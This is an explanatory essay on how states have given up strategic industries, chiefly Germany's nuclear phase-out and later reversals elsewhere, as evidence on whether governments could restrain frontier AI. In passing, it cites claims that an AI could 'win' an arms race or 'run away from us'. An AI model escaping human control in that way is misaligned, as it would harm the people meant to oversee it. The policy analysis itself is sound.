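# When countries give up strategic industries, and what this shows about restraint on AI

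## What a national exit is and why it is cited in the debate on AI

Governments sometimes close, stop supporting or decline to build an industry that they had treated as important to the nation. Germany shut its last nuclear power stations in 2023. The United States stopped paying for a supersonic airliner in 1971, and Sweden dropped its plans for an atomic bomb in the 1960s. People debating AI cite such cases because they bear on whether a state could slow or stop the development of the most powerful AI systems if it wanted to.

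In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for AI developers to slow down. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reported support from two of his main rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel criticizes the proposal in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026) and reports that the White House pushed back. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

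### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. AI restraint is a decision by a state, alone or with others, to slow, cap, pause or forgo that development. The term covers both a six-month pause and a permanent ban, which are unlikely to be equally hard to achieve.

A strategic industry is one that a government treats as important to national power, security or technological standing, beyond its ordinary profits. A deliberate exit is a government's decision to close, stop supporting or never build such an industry or technology when it could have kept or built it. A country that stops mining coal because its seams have run out has not made a deliberate exit, so its case has no bearing on AI.

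A country can exit an industry by winding it down or by forgoing it. Winding down means closing something that already operates, as Germany did with its reactors. Forgoing means declining to build something that is still planned, like the American airliner. A government that winds an industry down has to face the owners, workers and customers who lose by it, but people know roughly what the industry was worth. When a government forgoes an industry, fewer people can point to a loss, but the value given up is only a forecast, and it is easy to say afterwards that the project would never have worked.

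Most proposals for AI restraint ask states to forgo new models. People worried about AI risk who debated a pause in 2023 agreed on little, but Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* found some agreement on what a successful one would involve. Governments would ban models above some threshold, such as those trained with more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4, and leave smaller models and new uses alone. The comparison with an unbuilt airliner is loose, because the companies that would build the next model already have staff, data centres and paying customers. A state that forbade that model would also be cutting into a working industry.

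### The inference from past exits

Altman told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", consciously paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the remark in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) as a piece of Silicon Valley common sense. Turned into an argument about states, it goes like this:

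1. No state gives up a technology that is valuable to it.
2. Frontier AI is valuable to any state able to build it.
3. So no state will give up frontier AI, and working for AI restraint is futile.

One counterexample is enough to disprove the first premise, and history has several. But this proves little, because the premise could still be true if "never" were weakened to "hardly ever" or "never when the stakes are this high".

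Past national exits are evidence that a state could give up frontier AI only if those cases resemble AI in the respects that made exit possible. A reactor and a language model have almost nothing in common as machines, but this weakens the comparison only if the differences help explain why a government was able to give up the reactor. If the resemblance fails, AI restraint may still be possible, but these cases would not be evidence for it.

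### The case that restraint is ordinary

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts disputed the assumption that slowing a technology would be radical and unheard of. She was writing mainly for people who already feared that AI might cause human extinction but had, in her experience, dismissed slowing it down without much thought. She argued that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Many have no value, so nobody makes them, but she also listed some that she guessed to be very valuable and that people had drastically slowed over safety or ethical concerns. The US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Molecular biologists called a moratorium on some early recombinant DNA experiments. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic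 modification of people, although no explicit international agreement forbids it and, in her view, a country that went ahead would gain a competitive edge.

She also doubted that economic forces are as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If such a valuable drug could go undeveloped for a decade, even an obstacle that can be overcome can delay a valuable technology for a long time.

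Grace's list is uneven evidence about states. Regulators, ethics boards and stigma caused most of the delays, and few of the entries are strategic industries. People die when a vaccine is delayed, but the country does not become weaker than its rivals. The list does include nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but Grace adds in brackets that "maybe these just aren't useful". If they aren't, restraint on them is weaker evidence that states would give up a technology that is useful.

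Rivalry is where most readers would object, and she answered with a simple game. Two players each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. That is an arms race. She then changed the game so that any building destroys everyone's ten units, first with certainty and then with a probability of one half. The payoffs to one player come out as follows:

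| | No risk of ruin | 50% risk of ruin | Certain ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds alone | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Holds back while the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If there is no risk of ruin, each player does best to build whatever the other does, and if ruin is certain, building is never worthwhile. At a 50% risk, each does best to copy the other, so mutual restraint is stable if both sides expect it. With these payoffs, the arms race lasts until the risk reaches 45%, and above 90% no sensible player builds. Grace says she made up the numbers, and a government that puts the risk at 5% is still in the first column or close to it. The example therefore supports only the narrower point that whether rivals are in an arms race depends on what they believe about the danger, so nobody can infer an arms race from their rivalry alone.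 She continued this argument the following year in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023). According to its abstract, one side can in theory win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI arms race may be the AI.

### Abandoned technologies and forgotten ones

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, surveyed the history of technological restraint in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The survey defines restraint more strictly than most, as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it, and gives a long list of what he calls candidate cases.

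Some of the cases cited are only delays. Weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle because nobody thought of it, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Neither is an exit, since neither involved a government decision. Other cases fit much better. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had undertaken or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, with some 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, never got past the planning stage. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early national computer network. One case concerns AI itself. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and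 moved the money to applied computing.

Maas thinks this list is probably too short, because people remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, while a weapon that nobody built becomes an obscure footnote or goes unrecorded. Even when the record survives, later readers tend to misread the motive. They assume that the technology was never viable, that the government knew this, and that it would have raced ahead if it had seen a chance. So people who estimate the odds of restraint from memory will set them too low.

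The argument is sound, but it supports less than it may seem to. Forgotten projects surely include many real duds. Counting them adds to the number of exits, but not to the number in which a state gave up something valuable, and only those exits are evidence against the futility claim. Maas says that in some cases officials did think the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, that in others infighting or political instability decided the matter, and that in "a few cases" the real driver was concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure. He also does not offer the history as a blueprint for AI, which he thinks lacks several features that made earlier restraint easier. His later work still emphasizes choice, and The Living Library's summary of his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* calls AI's trajectory "not preordained".

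### The case that technology spreads anyway

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote the best-known statement of the opposite view, *The Coming Wave* (2023), with Michael Bhaskar. In the opening (Porchlight Books, *The Coming Wave*, 2024), he writes that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use and eventually spreads everywhere, a pattern he calls a "seemingly immutable law". He concludes that containing the next wave, made up of AI and synthetic biology, appears "not possible". He sets a high bar for containment, describing it as an overarching ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage (Suleyman, *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave*, 2025).

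The evidence is a count of general-purpose technologies, those used across the whole economy, such as printing or electricity. Air University's review of *The Coming Wave* puts the count at 24 so far, all of which spread across the globe, and says that, according to Suleyman, past attempts at containment largely failed. The Ottoman restrictions on printing are one of his examples. He expects AI to be even harder to contain. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in a review of the book, list the four features he blames: the new technologies have uses everywhere, evolve very fast, give small groups outsized power, and increasingly act on their own.

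If he is right, an airliner and a reprocessing plant are the wrong things to compare with AI, because neither was ever going to transform the whole economy. This is a serious objection, but the count of 24 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it has another form of the problem of forgotten cases. A technology is called "general-purpose" partly because it has spread, so one that governments suppressed early would never have made the list. The count of 24 out of 24 is therefore little evidence of how often suppression works.

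The Ottoman restrictions on printing failed in the end, but the first Ottoman Turkish press began work only in the 1720s, more than two and a half centuries after Gutenberg. That is encouraging for someone who wants to delay frontier AI by twenty years, though not for someone who wants it never to exist. Lovely makes the same point in The Guardian. He grants that nobody can rule out human-level AI over many millennia, but says it still matters a good deal whether it arrives in five years or a hundred.

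Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) have since sharpened the futility claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, so they have an interest in the answer, but their argument still deserves attention. They accept that the United States nearly ended nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do much the same job for a similar price. Nuclear power had a substitute, meaning another way of getting most of what the abandoned industry provided. They argue that the real test is a technology with unique powers, such as the nuclear weapon, which many states built and kept. They count human cloning as a genuine exception, but a weak one, since its advantages would take decades or centuries to arrive. They conclude that states may delay a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military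 advantages", but cannot forgo it.

This version is much harder to refute than "never", because most of the popular counterexamples do not meet its conditions, but its own examples give it only mixed support. Barnett and colleagues cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and the American controls on encryption software in the 1990s. In both cases a government tried to stop others from getting something, and Britain fully intended to keep its own machines. The failure of these controls shows that knowledge spreads, but not that a government cannot give up something it has. The record on nuclear weapons offers evidence for both sides, since some states kept the bomb but far more started towards it and stopped.

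Suleyman's later statements are hard to reconcile with a simple belief in inevitability. In November 2025 he announced a Microsoft effort to build superintelligence that would remain "subservient to humans", as he told Axios in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). The next month he said Microsoft would drop any system that might "run away from us" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*). He was speaking on a Bloomberg programme that Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* identifies as The Mishal Husain Show. By September 2026 he was calling for tighter guardrails (Hunt, 2026, *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species*). These statements don't directly contradict the book, because he had more or less predicted that the technology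 would carry on elsewhere even if one company stopped.

### What an exit cost, and why that matters

Both sides of the debate have to ask whether a government gave up an industry out of caution or because it wasn't worth keeping. An exit shows that a state can accept a loss for the sake of caution if the industry was valuable and the state left it to avoid harm. Closing an industry that was losing money and had no other use shows only sound financial judgment. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* makes this distinction by separately listing "resisted technological temptations", in which worry about harm to others overcame a real incentive.

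In practice, it is hard to tell whether a country gave up an industry out of restraint or because it was losing money. A strategic industry can lose money every year and still be worth having for the skills it keeps in the country or the weapons it could make in a war, so losses alone don't prove that an exit was painless. Fear can also raise costs. If voters worry about reactors, the government adds safety rules that make the plants expensive, then closes them for being expensive. Officials make the motive harder to identify by giving whichever reason sounds better at the time.

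Exits in which a country gave up little are also somewhat relevant to AI. Grace points out that if the best available understanding were that a certain kind of AI would ruin whoever built it, that AI would be worthless, and not building it would take no more self-denial than not building any other useless machine. On that view, the hard part is convincing governments of the danger. But most governments see great value in frontier AI and an uncertain risk, so the useful lessons for them come from exits in which a country gave up something valuable.

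The same questions apply to every case. What did the state give up? How much was it worth to the decision-makers at the time? Did they give it up to avoid harm, to save money, or for a domestic political reason that happened to favor the same choice?

The third question is who else could supply what a country gives up, or exploit its absence. A country that closes its reactors can often buy electricity from a neighbour without giving that neighbour power over its survival. With AI, the worry is that rivals could exploit the absence, and there has already been a small example. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* reports that the company noted the vulnerability at issue could already be reproduced in rival systems.

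The last question is whether the exit lasted. Some governments repeal the exit law, while others keep it but let the industry gradually return. An exit may last because of continuing conviction, or because of lock-in, where dismantled plant, lost skills or settled compensation have made a return too expensive. The difference matters for AI because a paused laboratory can keep its chips and staff, and could start again within weeks.

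## Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germany ran 37 reactors between 1961 and 2023, and they supplied up to 30% of its electricity, according to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026). Closing them took 23 years from the first agreement with the owners, and the country changed its policy twice in that time. The government ordered the plants shut while they were still profitable, mainly because it feared an accident. The case therefore comes closer than most to a state giving up something valuable as a precaution.

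### From local protests to a national law

Opposition to nuclear power began locally in the 1970s, when people protested at several sites where companies were building or planning reactors. Lower Saxony's government wanted to bury highly radioactive waste near the village of Gorleben, which became a symbol for hundreds of thousands of opponents, and the repository never went ahead. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) describes opposition to nuclear power as one of the founding pillars of the Green party, which began in 1980. In 1986 the Chernobyl disaster spread fallout over much of Germany, and even people who lived nowhere near a reactor began to worry about reactors. The last new German reactor started up in 1989.

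In 1998 the Greens entered the national government as junior partner to Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats (SPD). The coalition banned new reactors and bargained with the utilities over the existing ones. The two sides reached an agreement in 2000 and signed it in 2001, and a law of 22 April 2002 put it into force.

That law gave each plant an allowance instead of a closing date. The allowance was a fixed amount of electricity, counted from 1 January 2000, and the plant had to close once it had produced that amount. Owners could move allowances from an old plant to a newer one, closing their worst plants early and running their best ones for longer. The allowances implied that the last reactor would close in about 2022, but an owner could also delay a plant's closure by running it less, until after the next election if that looked worthwhile.

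### The extension and its reversal

After the 2009 election, Angela Merkel's conservatives formed a coalition with the pro-business Free Democrats that wanted to keep nuclear power longer as a "bridging technology". Its law of 8 December 2010 raised the plants' production allowances by an average of 12 years' output each, which moved the last closure into the 2030s. In return, the owners had to pay a new tax on nuclear fuel.

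The extension lasted a little over three months. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted down. Four days later the German government took eight older reactors off the grid. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates that about 250,000 people joined protests across Germany in the following weeks. By May the government had decided on a complete exit by the end of 2022. A law of 31 July 2011 cancelled the extra allowances and, for the first time, gave every plant a fixed closing date. The eight reactors never restarted, and the other nine would close in stages.

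German reactors were no more dangerous in April 2011 than in February. Merkel was responding to a change in what the public would accept. Her reversal was also less radical than it looked, because it returned Germany to roughly the 2002 timetable. The ban on new reactors was already in place, the owners had agreed to an exit in principle, and officials had worked out how much each plant could produce. Without that earlier bargain, a government probably could not have passed a full exit in under five months.

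The timetable was under the most strain in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Germany had been getting 55% of its natural gas and more than half of its hard coal from Russia, Deschenes notes, and its last three reactors had to close that December. The government at first reaffirmed the date, but the governing parties quarrelled as gas ran short. The Greens would accept only a brief reserve role for two of the plants, while the Free Democrats wanted all three to run into 2024. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz overruled both and ordered that the three could run until 15 April 2023. Parliament changed the law to match, and the plants closed on that day, so the severe energy crisis delayed the exit by three and a half months.

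### How the owners came to accept it

E.ON, RWE, EnBW and Sweden's state-owned Vattenfall owned most of the industry. They had a strong interest in stopping the exit, which the allowances of 2002 were the first to weaken. Owners lost the right to run their plants indefinitely, but were promised that they could sell a known amount of electricity before closing them. The allowance for the Mülheim-Kärlich plant also settled an unrelated dispute, as its owner agreed in return to drop a liability claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and an application for a licence.

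The companies opposed the law of 2011 in public and in private, but Jarvis and colleagues point to two things that may have softened their resistance. The fuel tax would have taken much of the profit from the extra years. The same companies also owned large coal and gas plants, which earned more once the reactors had gone. By their estimate the closures cut the yearly operating profit of Germany's nuclear plants by $1.6 billion, or 35%, and raised that of its lignite and hard coal plants by about $0.7 billion. (The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the fuel tax in 2017, but in 2011 the owners could not count on that.)

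Subsidiaries of three of the big suppliers, together with a company that operated a single plant, challenged the 2011 law in the Federal Constitutional Court. None of them challenged the 2002 decision to end nuclear power. The court ruled mostly in the government's favour (Federal Constitutional Court, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2016).

German law requires compensation for expropriation, but the court held that the closures were not an expropriation. In an expropriation the state or somebody else acquires the property, and nobody had acquired the plants. The phase-out law only limited what the owners could do with them. Such limits must still be proportionate, but legislators have unusually wide leeway over nuclear plants because the plants affect so much of the public. The court also accepted that parliament could react to Fukushima even though the accident had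 revealed no new danger in Germany. It reasoned that, for a high-risk technology that depends on public acceptance, parliament may take into account an event that changes only people's awareness of the risk.

Parliament could therefore cancel the extra 12 years without paying for the lost output. The companies had done nothing to earn those allowances, which were a political decision in their favour, and they had held them too briefly to have reorganised their business around them. The court sided with the owners on two narrower points:

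- Two companies could not use up their allowances of 2002 before the new closing dates. Those allowances were themselves compensation for accepting the exit, and competitors would be able to use all of theirs.
- Some owners had invested in their plants between 8 December 2010 and 16 March 2011, trusting a law that parliament had only just passed. They deserved some settlement for money that the reversal had wasted.

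Parliament needed two attempts to fix this. Its 2018 law provided for up to €1 billion in compensation, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. The law would take effect only if the European Commission approved it or formally confirmed, in binding form, that no approval was needed. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) explains that the law never took effect because the Commission's staff sent only an informal letter. The judges also found the law's substance inadequate because it required the companies to try to sell their unused allowances to competitors first, without telling them which terms they would have to accept.

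In March 2021 the government agreed to pay the four companies €2.428 billion, according to ANSA's *Germany to compensate energy firms 2.4bn euros for nuclear* (2021). Vattenfall received €1.425 billion and RWE €880 million, largely for electricity they could no longer produce. EnBW received €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million for investments made after the extension, Greentech Media reported. The companies dropped all their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's international arbitration case against Germany, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Vattenfall's chief executive, Anna Borg, told S&P Global that the deal was "in the end" acceptable.

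The price was low, at less than two years of the operating profit that nuclear plants lost through the closures, on the estimate above. This was because the companies gave up their unlimited licences in a 2002 deal, and the court measured their losses mainly against that deal. A government that closed a profitable industry without such a history could expect to pay more, or at least to face a longer dispute over the amount.

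### What the closures cost everyone else

The owners lost much less than the public did. The most detailed estimate of the social cost, from Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (*Journal of the European Economic Association*, 2022), is €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution.

Measuring the effect of a closure requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, so the economists asked how much less coal Germany would have burned if the reactors had still been running. Comparing 2010 with later years is misleading because coal got cheaper over the period and wind and solar power grew quickly. Germany's coal plants produced about as much in 2017 as in 2010, which makes it look as if coal replaced none of the lost nuclear power.

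They used hourly data on the German power system from 2010 to 2019. Hourly output data for individual plants existed only from 2015, so they used those years to train a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how much each plant would produce in a given hour. Its inputs included electricity demand minus wind, solar and nuclear output, each plant's running cost relative to its rivals', and details such as the weather and whether the plant also sold heat. They treated each border crossing as a power plant so the model could also predict imports.

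They then ran the model twice, once with the closures as they happened and once with the closed reactors still producing. In the second run, other plants had less demand to meet, and the model predicted which of them would have cut back. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the exit. The predictions were only moderately good for a single plant in a single hour, but over a whole year they explained more than 90% of the variation between plants, and the cost estimate depends on the yearly totals.

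Coal-fired electricity and net imports replaced most of the reactors' output. In the 2020 version of their paper, which covers the years to 2017, Jarvis and colleagues report that nuclear output fell by about 53 terawatt-hours a year, while hard coal generation rose by 28.5, net imports by 10.2 and gas generation by 8.3. Carbon dioxide emissions from power plants were 13% higher than they would have been without the phase-out, and wholesale electricity cost 3.9% more. The extra air pollution killed an estimated 1,100 people a year.

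The estimated cost of the phase-out fell substantially between drafts of a study by Jarvis and colleagues. Their 2019 working paper put it at about $12 billion a year. Of this, $8.7 billion was the value of lives lost to air pollution, $1.8 billion was climate damage and $1.6 billion was the higher cost of generating electricity. The paper valued the benefits, which were a lower risk of accidents and avoided waste storage costs, at only $0.2 billion.

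An intermediate version in Jarvis (2020), in *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation*, explains part of the drop. Its central figure was about €3 billion, with a range from €1.4 billion to €8.7 billion. Jarvis now assumed that the exit had pushed Germany to build more wind and solar power than it otherwise would have. He also counted the full cost of keeping old reactors open, about €30 per megawatt-hour, while the first version had counted only about a third of that. But these two changes together account for perhaps $3 billion of the drop. Most of the rest probably comes from the treatment of deaths, to which the total was always most sensitive. In the 2020 version, valuing a statistical life at the low official figure of $3 million, instead of $7.9 million, cut the total to $6.4 billion. Estimating pollution from air monitors, rather than from reported emissions, halved the cost of the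 deaths.

Renuart and Li (2024), in *Environmental impact of 2011 Germany’s nuclear shutdown*, used a different counterfactual. They built a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other European countries that had followed a similar path before 2011, and compared its emissions with Germany's actual emissions. They also found that the shutdown had harmed the environment. Because two such different methods agree, it is hard to argue that the closures did no damage.

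*What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?* (Emblemsvåg, 2024) considers an alternative history starting in 2002. It concludes that Germany would have spent about €600 billion less had it kept its reactors instead of speeding up renewables, and €332 billion less had it also built new ones. In their *Critical response to the scientific article*, Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues at Germany's Fraunhofer institutes argue that Emblemsvåg counted most of the spending on renewables twice, by adding €309 billion in subsidies to the €387 billion that the subsidies had helped to pay for. Without the €309 billion, nearly all of the smaller saving disappears and about half of the larger one. They also say that he should have modelled the costs of the whole energy system with and without reactors.

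The starting point also matters for the Jarvis study. It assumes that, without the phase-out, every closed reactor would have kept running to the end of the period, which is a fair reading of the law as it stood in early March 2011. Under the 2002 law, some of those plants would have used up their allowances and closed anyway. The study therefore measures the cost of losing the reactors, and Merkel's decision accounts for only part of that cost when compared with the plan she had inherited.

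In the 2020 version, Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely a nuclear disaster would have to be for the exit to be worth its cost. At $12 billion a year over 21 years, the exit would cost about $250 billion. The highest estimates of Fukushima's cost are around $750 billion, so the exit would break even if the chance of such an accident in Germany over those years were one in three. The same calculation with the published range gives a chance between one in ten and one in four. The paper also cites an estimate for the world's reactors that implies a chance of about 1% at most for Germany's share. An accident in a country as crowded as Germany might well cost more than Fukushima did, but for the exit to break even it would have to cost about ten times as much, even on the assumptions most favorable to the exit.

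Germans nevertheless supported the exit, with 81% in favour in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people can picture a nuclear accident, especially if they remember Chernobyl, whereas nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. The exit is evidence that a rich democracy can bear a real loss for years to avoid a danger that is small by most estimates. It helped that the loss was spread thinly, and that Germany could replace the nuclear electricity by burning coal and buying from neighbours such as France, which had kept its reactors.

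### The dispute over restarting the reactors

By 2026 Germany's leaders regretted the exit. Merz, the conservative chancellor, has called it a mistake. Katherina Reiche, his economy and energy minister, called it "a huge mistake" at a conference in Houston (World Nuclear News, *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'*). In March 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the German president of the European Commission, called Europe's turn away from nuclear power a "strategic mistake". Merz replied within days that he regretted the decision of earlier governments but that Germany could not reverse it.

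A group of former managers of German nuclear plants disagreed, writing to Merz in June 2026 that restarting the recently closed plants was technically possible. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) describes the letter and the study behind it, by the Radiant Energy Group and the German pro-nuclear association Nuklearia. The study concludes that up to 14 reactors could return to service and that their electricity would be cheap enough to attract investors without subsidies.

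The technical obstacle to a restart is that all the plants are in some stage of decommissioning. The managers answer that the sites, buildings and many components remain, and that skilled staff are still available, partly because plants of German or similar design still run in countries such as Spain and Switzerland. The managers know the plants well, but they and their study's sponsors also advocate a restart, and nobody has tested their claim by rebuilding a half-dismantled reactor in Germany. Even they concede in the study that dismantling damages the plants, and they urge a quick decision. They assume that dismantling will stop and preparations for a restart will begin in January 2027.

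Under the Atomic Energy Act, each plant lost its right to produce electricity on its closing date. Restarting a plant would therefore require amending the act, obtaining new permits and environmental assessments, and suspending its dismantling. An ordinary majority in parliament could amend the act, but the permits would still take time.

Merz does not currently have that majority. His conservatives support nuclear power, but the SPD, his coalition partner, rejects it. Carsten Schneider, the SPD environment minister, said nuclear power had already cost taxpayers billions and that better alternatives had long existed. To outvote the SPD, the conservatives would need the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), and Merz has said he will not work with it.

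A parliament more favourable to nuclear power would still have to find someone to run the plants. The letter acknowledges that the present operators have no interest in a restart under current rules, but says other investors would come forward if the law allowed it. RWE's chief executive, Markus Krebber, has also ruled out the small new reactors that some politicians favour, because no supplier will commit to a fixed price and construction time.

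The debate continued in late November 2026, when an expert council of the think tank R21 called for a larger role for nuclear power, as Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026) reported. Merz's claim that Germany cannot go back reflects the politics of his coalition more than the condition of the reactors. An election could change the coalition, but the longer the dismantling goes on, the fewer reactors a new government will be able to restart.

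## Nuclear phase-outs that were reversed

Germany's last reactors have been off for less than four years, too short a time to judge how durable an exit is. Other countries have also decided to leave nuclear power, some of them decades ago, and most have since changed course. At a summit in Paris on 10 March 2026, von der Leyen criticised Europe's turn away from nuclear power and said that its share of Europe's electricity had fallen from a third in 1990 to close to 15%, according to Bloomberg's *EU Made ‘Mistake’ in Phasing Out Nuclear, Von Der Leyen Says* (2026). EU statistics for 2024 put the share nearer 23%, so she may have been using a different measure. Exits explain only part of the decline, because countries that kept nuclear power also built few reactors after 1990.

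How much a country gave up depends on how many of its reactors had closed by the time it reversed the phase-out. Most were still running in Sweden, South Korea and Belgium. In Italy and Taiwan, all of them had closed or were about to. Switzerland and Spain have not yet repealed their phase-outs.

### Repeal while most reactors were still running

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. All three options on the ballot involved phasing it out, and parliament then set 2010 as the final date. But the winning option allowed the utilities to finish the reactors they were already building, so Sweden went from six reactors to twelve by 1985.

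Only two reactors closed under Sweden's phase-out policy, in 1999 and 2005, both at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen. The last reactor was due to close in 2010. In June of that year, parliament voted 174 to 172 to repeal the phase-out and let companies replace old reactors on existing sites. The centre-right government's main arguments were climate change and security of supply.

Even after the repeal, owners closed four more reactors between 2015 and 2020 because they were no longer profitable, twice as many as the phase-out had closed. Six are still running. Parliament has since loosened the rules further and offered state loans and price guarantees. In June 2026 the government decided to take a 60% stake in Videberg Kraft, a company that plans to build three small reactors near the existing Ringhals plant. World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg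 Kraft* (2026) reports that the state may put in up to SEK34.3 billion of capital during construction, and that the company hopes to have its first unit running in the mid-2030s. Another company wants to build two large reactors at Barsebäck, where the two old ones are being dismantled, according to World Nuclear News' *Fourth application for Swedish state support for new nuclear* (2026).

South Korea's phase-out was much shorter and never became law. President Moon Jae-in announced it in June 2017 at the closing ceremony for the country's oldest reactor, Kori 1, which an earlier government had already agreed to shut. His government cancelled planned reactors and closed a second existing one, Wolsong 1, about three years before its licence ran out. Yoon Suk-yeol, who had campaigned against the policy, became president in May 2022 and formally dropped it that July. Kori 1 and Wolsong 1 stayed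 closed, but the other reactors kept running and work resumed on two of the cancelled ones.

On 31 January 2003, with green parties in government, Belgium passed a law that required all seven of its reactors to close and banned new ones. Parliament amended it in 2013 and 2015 to keep older reactors running, and none closed until September 2022. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the government was negotiating with Electrabel, the Belgian subsidiary of the French company Engie, to run the two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, until 2035. To secure the extension, the state took a half stake in the two reactors and accepted Engie's nuclear waste liabilities in return for €15 billion.

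In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed the 2003 phase-out law by a large majority. Three reactors had already closed, and two more still closed before the end of the year, according to the chronology in World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). The repeal ended the legal duty to close reactors, but keeping one open also requires a willing owner and the regulator's approval. For Doel 4 and Tihange 3, Electrabel had submitted a long safety file and then taken each unit offline for about three months of inspection and maintenance.

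The Belgian government now wants to buy all seven reactors, including the closed ones, and take on their staff and the duty to dismantle them. It has stopped the dismantling in the meantime. Critics fear safety problems and a bill in the billions, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Atomkraft* reports. The government and the seller have twice missed their target date for an outline deal and are now aiming for 12 December 2026, but they still have "significant differences" over the price. In October, Prime Minister Bart De Wever had draft laws ready to force a sale if the talks failed, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026).

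### Repeal after the reactors had gone

Italy had run four reactors when it held a referendum in November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl. The referendum covered narrower questions than whether to close them, such as the state's power to impose a site on an unwilling municipality and the payments to municipalities that accepted one. Voters struck down these provisions by large majorities, and the government took the result as a rejection of the whole nuclear programme. The last plants formally closed in 1990.

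Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to bring nuclear power back to Italy with a law in July 2009 that prepared the way for new reactors. In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, about 94% of voters in a second referendum rejected the plan. Italy therefore gave up nuclear power twice, although no one built a reactor in the almost two years between the law and the referendum.

Giorgia Meloni's government is making the current attempt. The lower house passed its bill on 4 June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate gave it final approval on 23 September by 81 to 51. According to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026), the law neither authorises a plant nor chooses a site. The law gives the government 12 months to write decrees on licensing, operation, dismantling and waste. The government wants small modular reactors, which supporters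 say would be safer and quicker to build than the large plants of the past. Any construction is still years away. Opponents could also seek a third referendum, since the second one stopped a law at about this stage.

Taiwan continued to close its reactors after voters had rejected the law behind the closures. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has opposed nuclear power since it was founded in 1986. Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026) describes this opposition as partly an environmental commitment and partly a way to challenge the Kuomintang, then the authoritarian ruling party, which had built the plants. The DPP wrote the goal of a "nuclear-free homeland" into an environmental law in 2002. After returning to power in 2016, it amended the Electricity Act to end nuclear power by 2025, with each of the six reactors closing when its 40-year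 licence expired.

In November 2018 voters abolished that amendment. Two months later the economics minister nevertheless said there would be no extensions or restarts, and the licences continued to expire. The last reactor, Maanshan 2, stopped in May 2025. Days earlier the legislature, where opposition parties had a majority, had changed the rules to allow reactors to run for 60 years.

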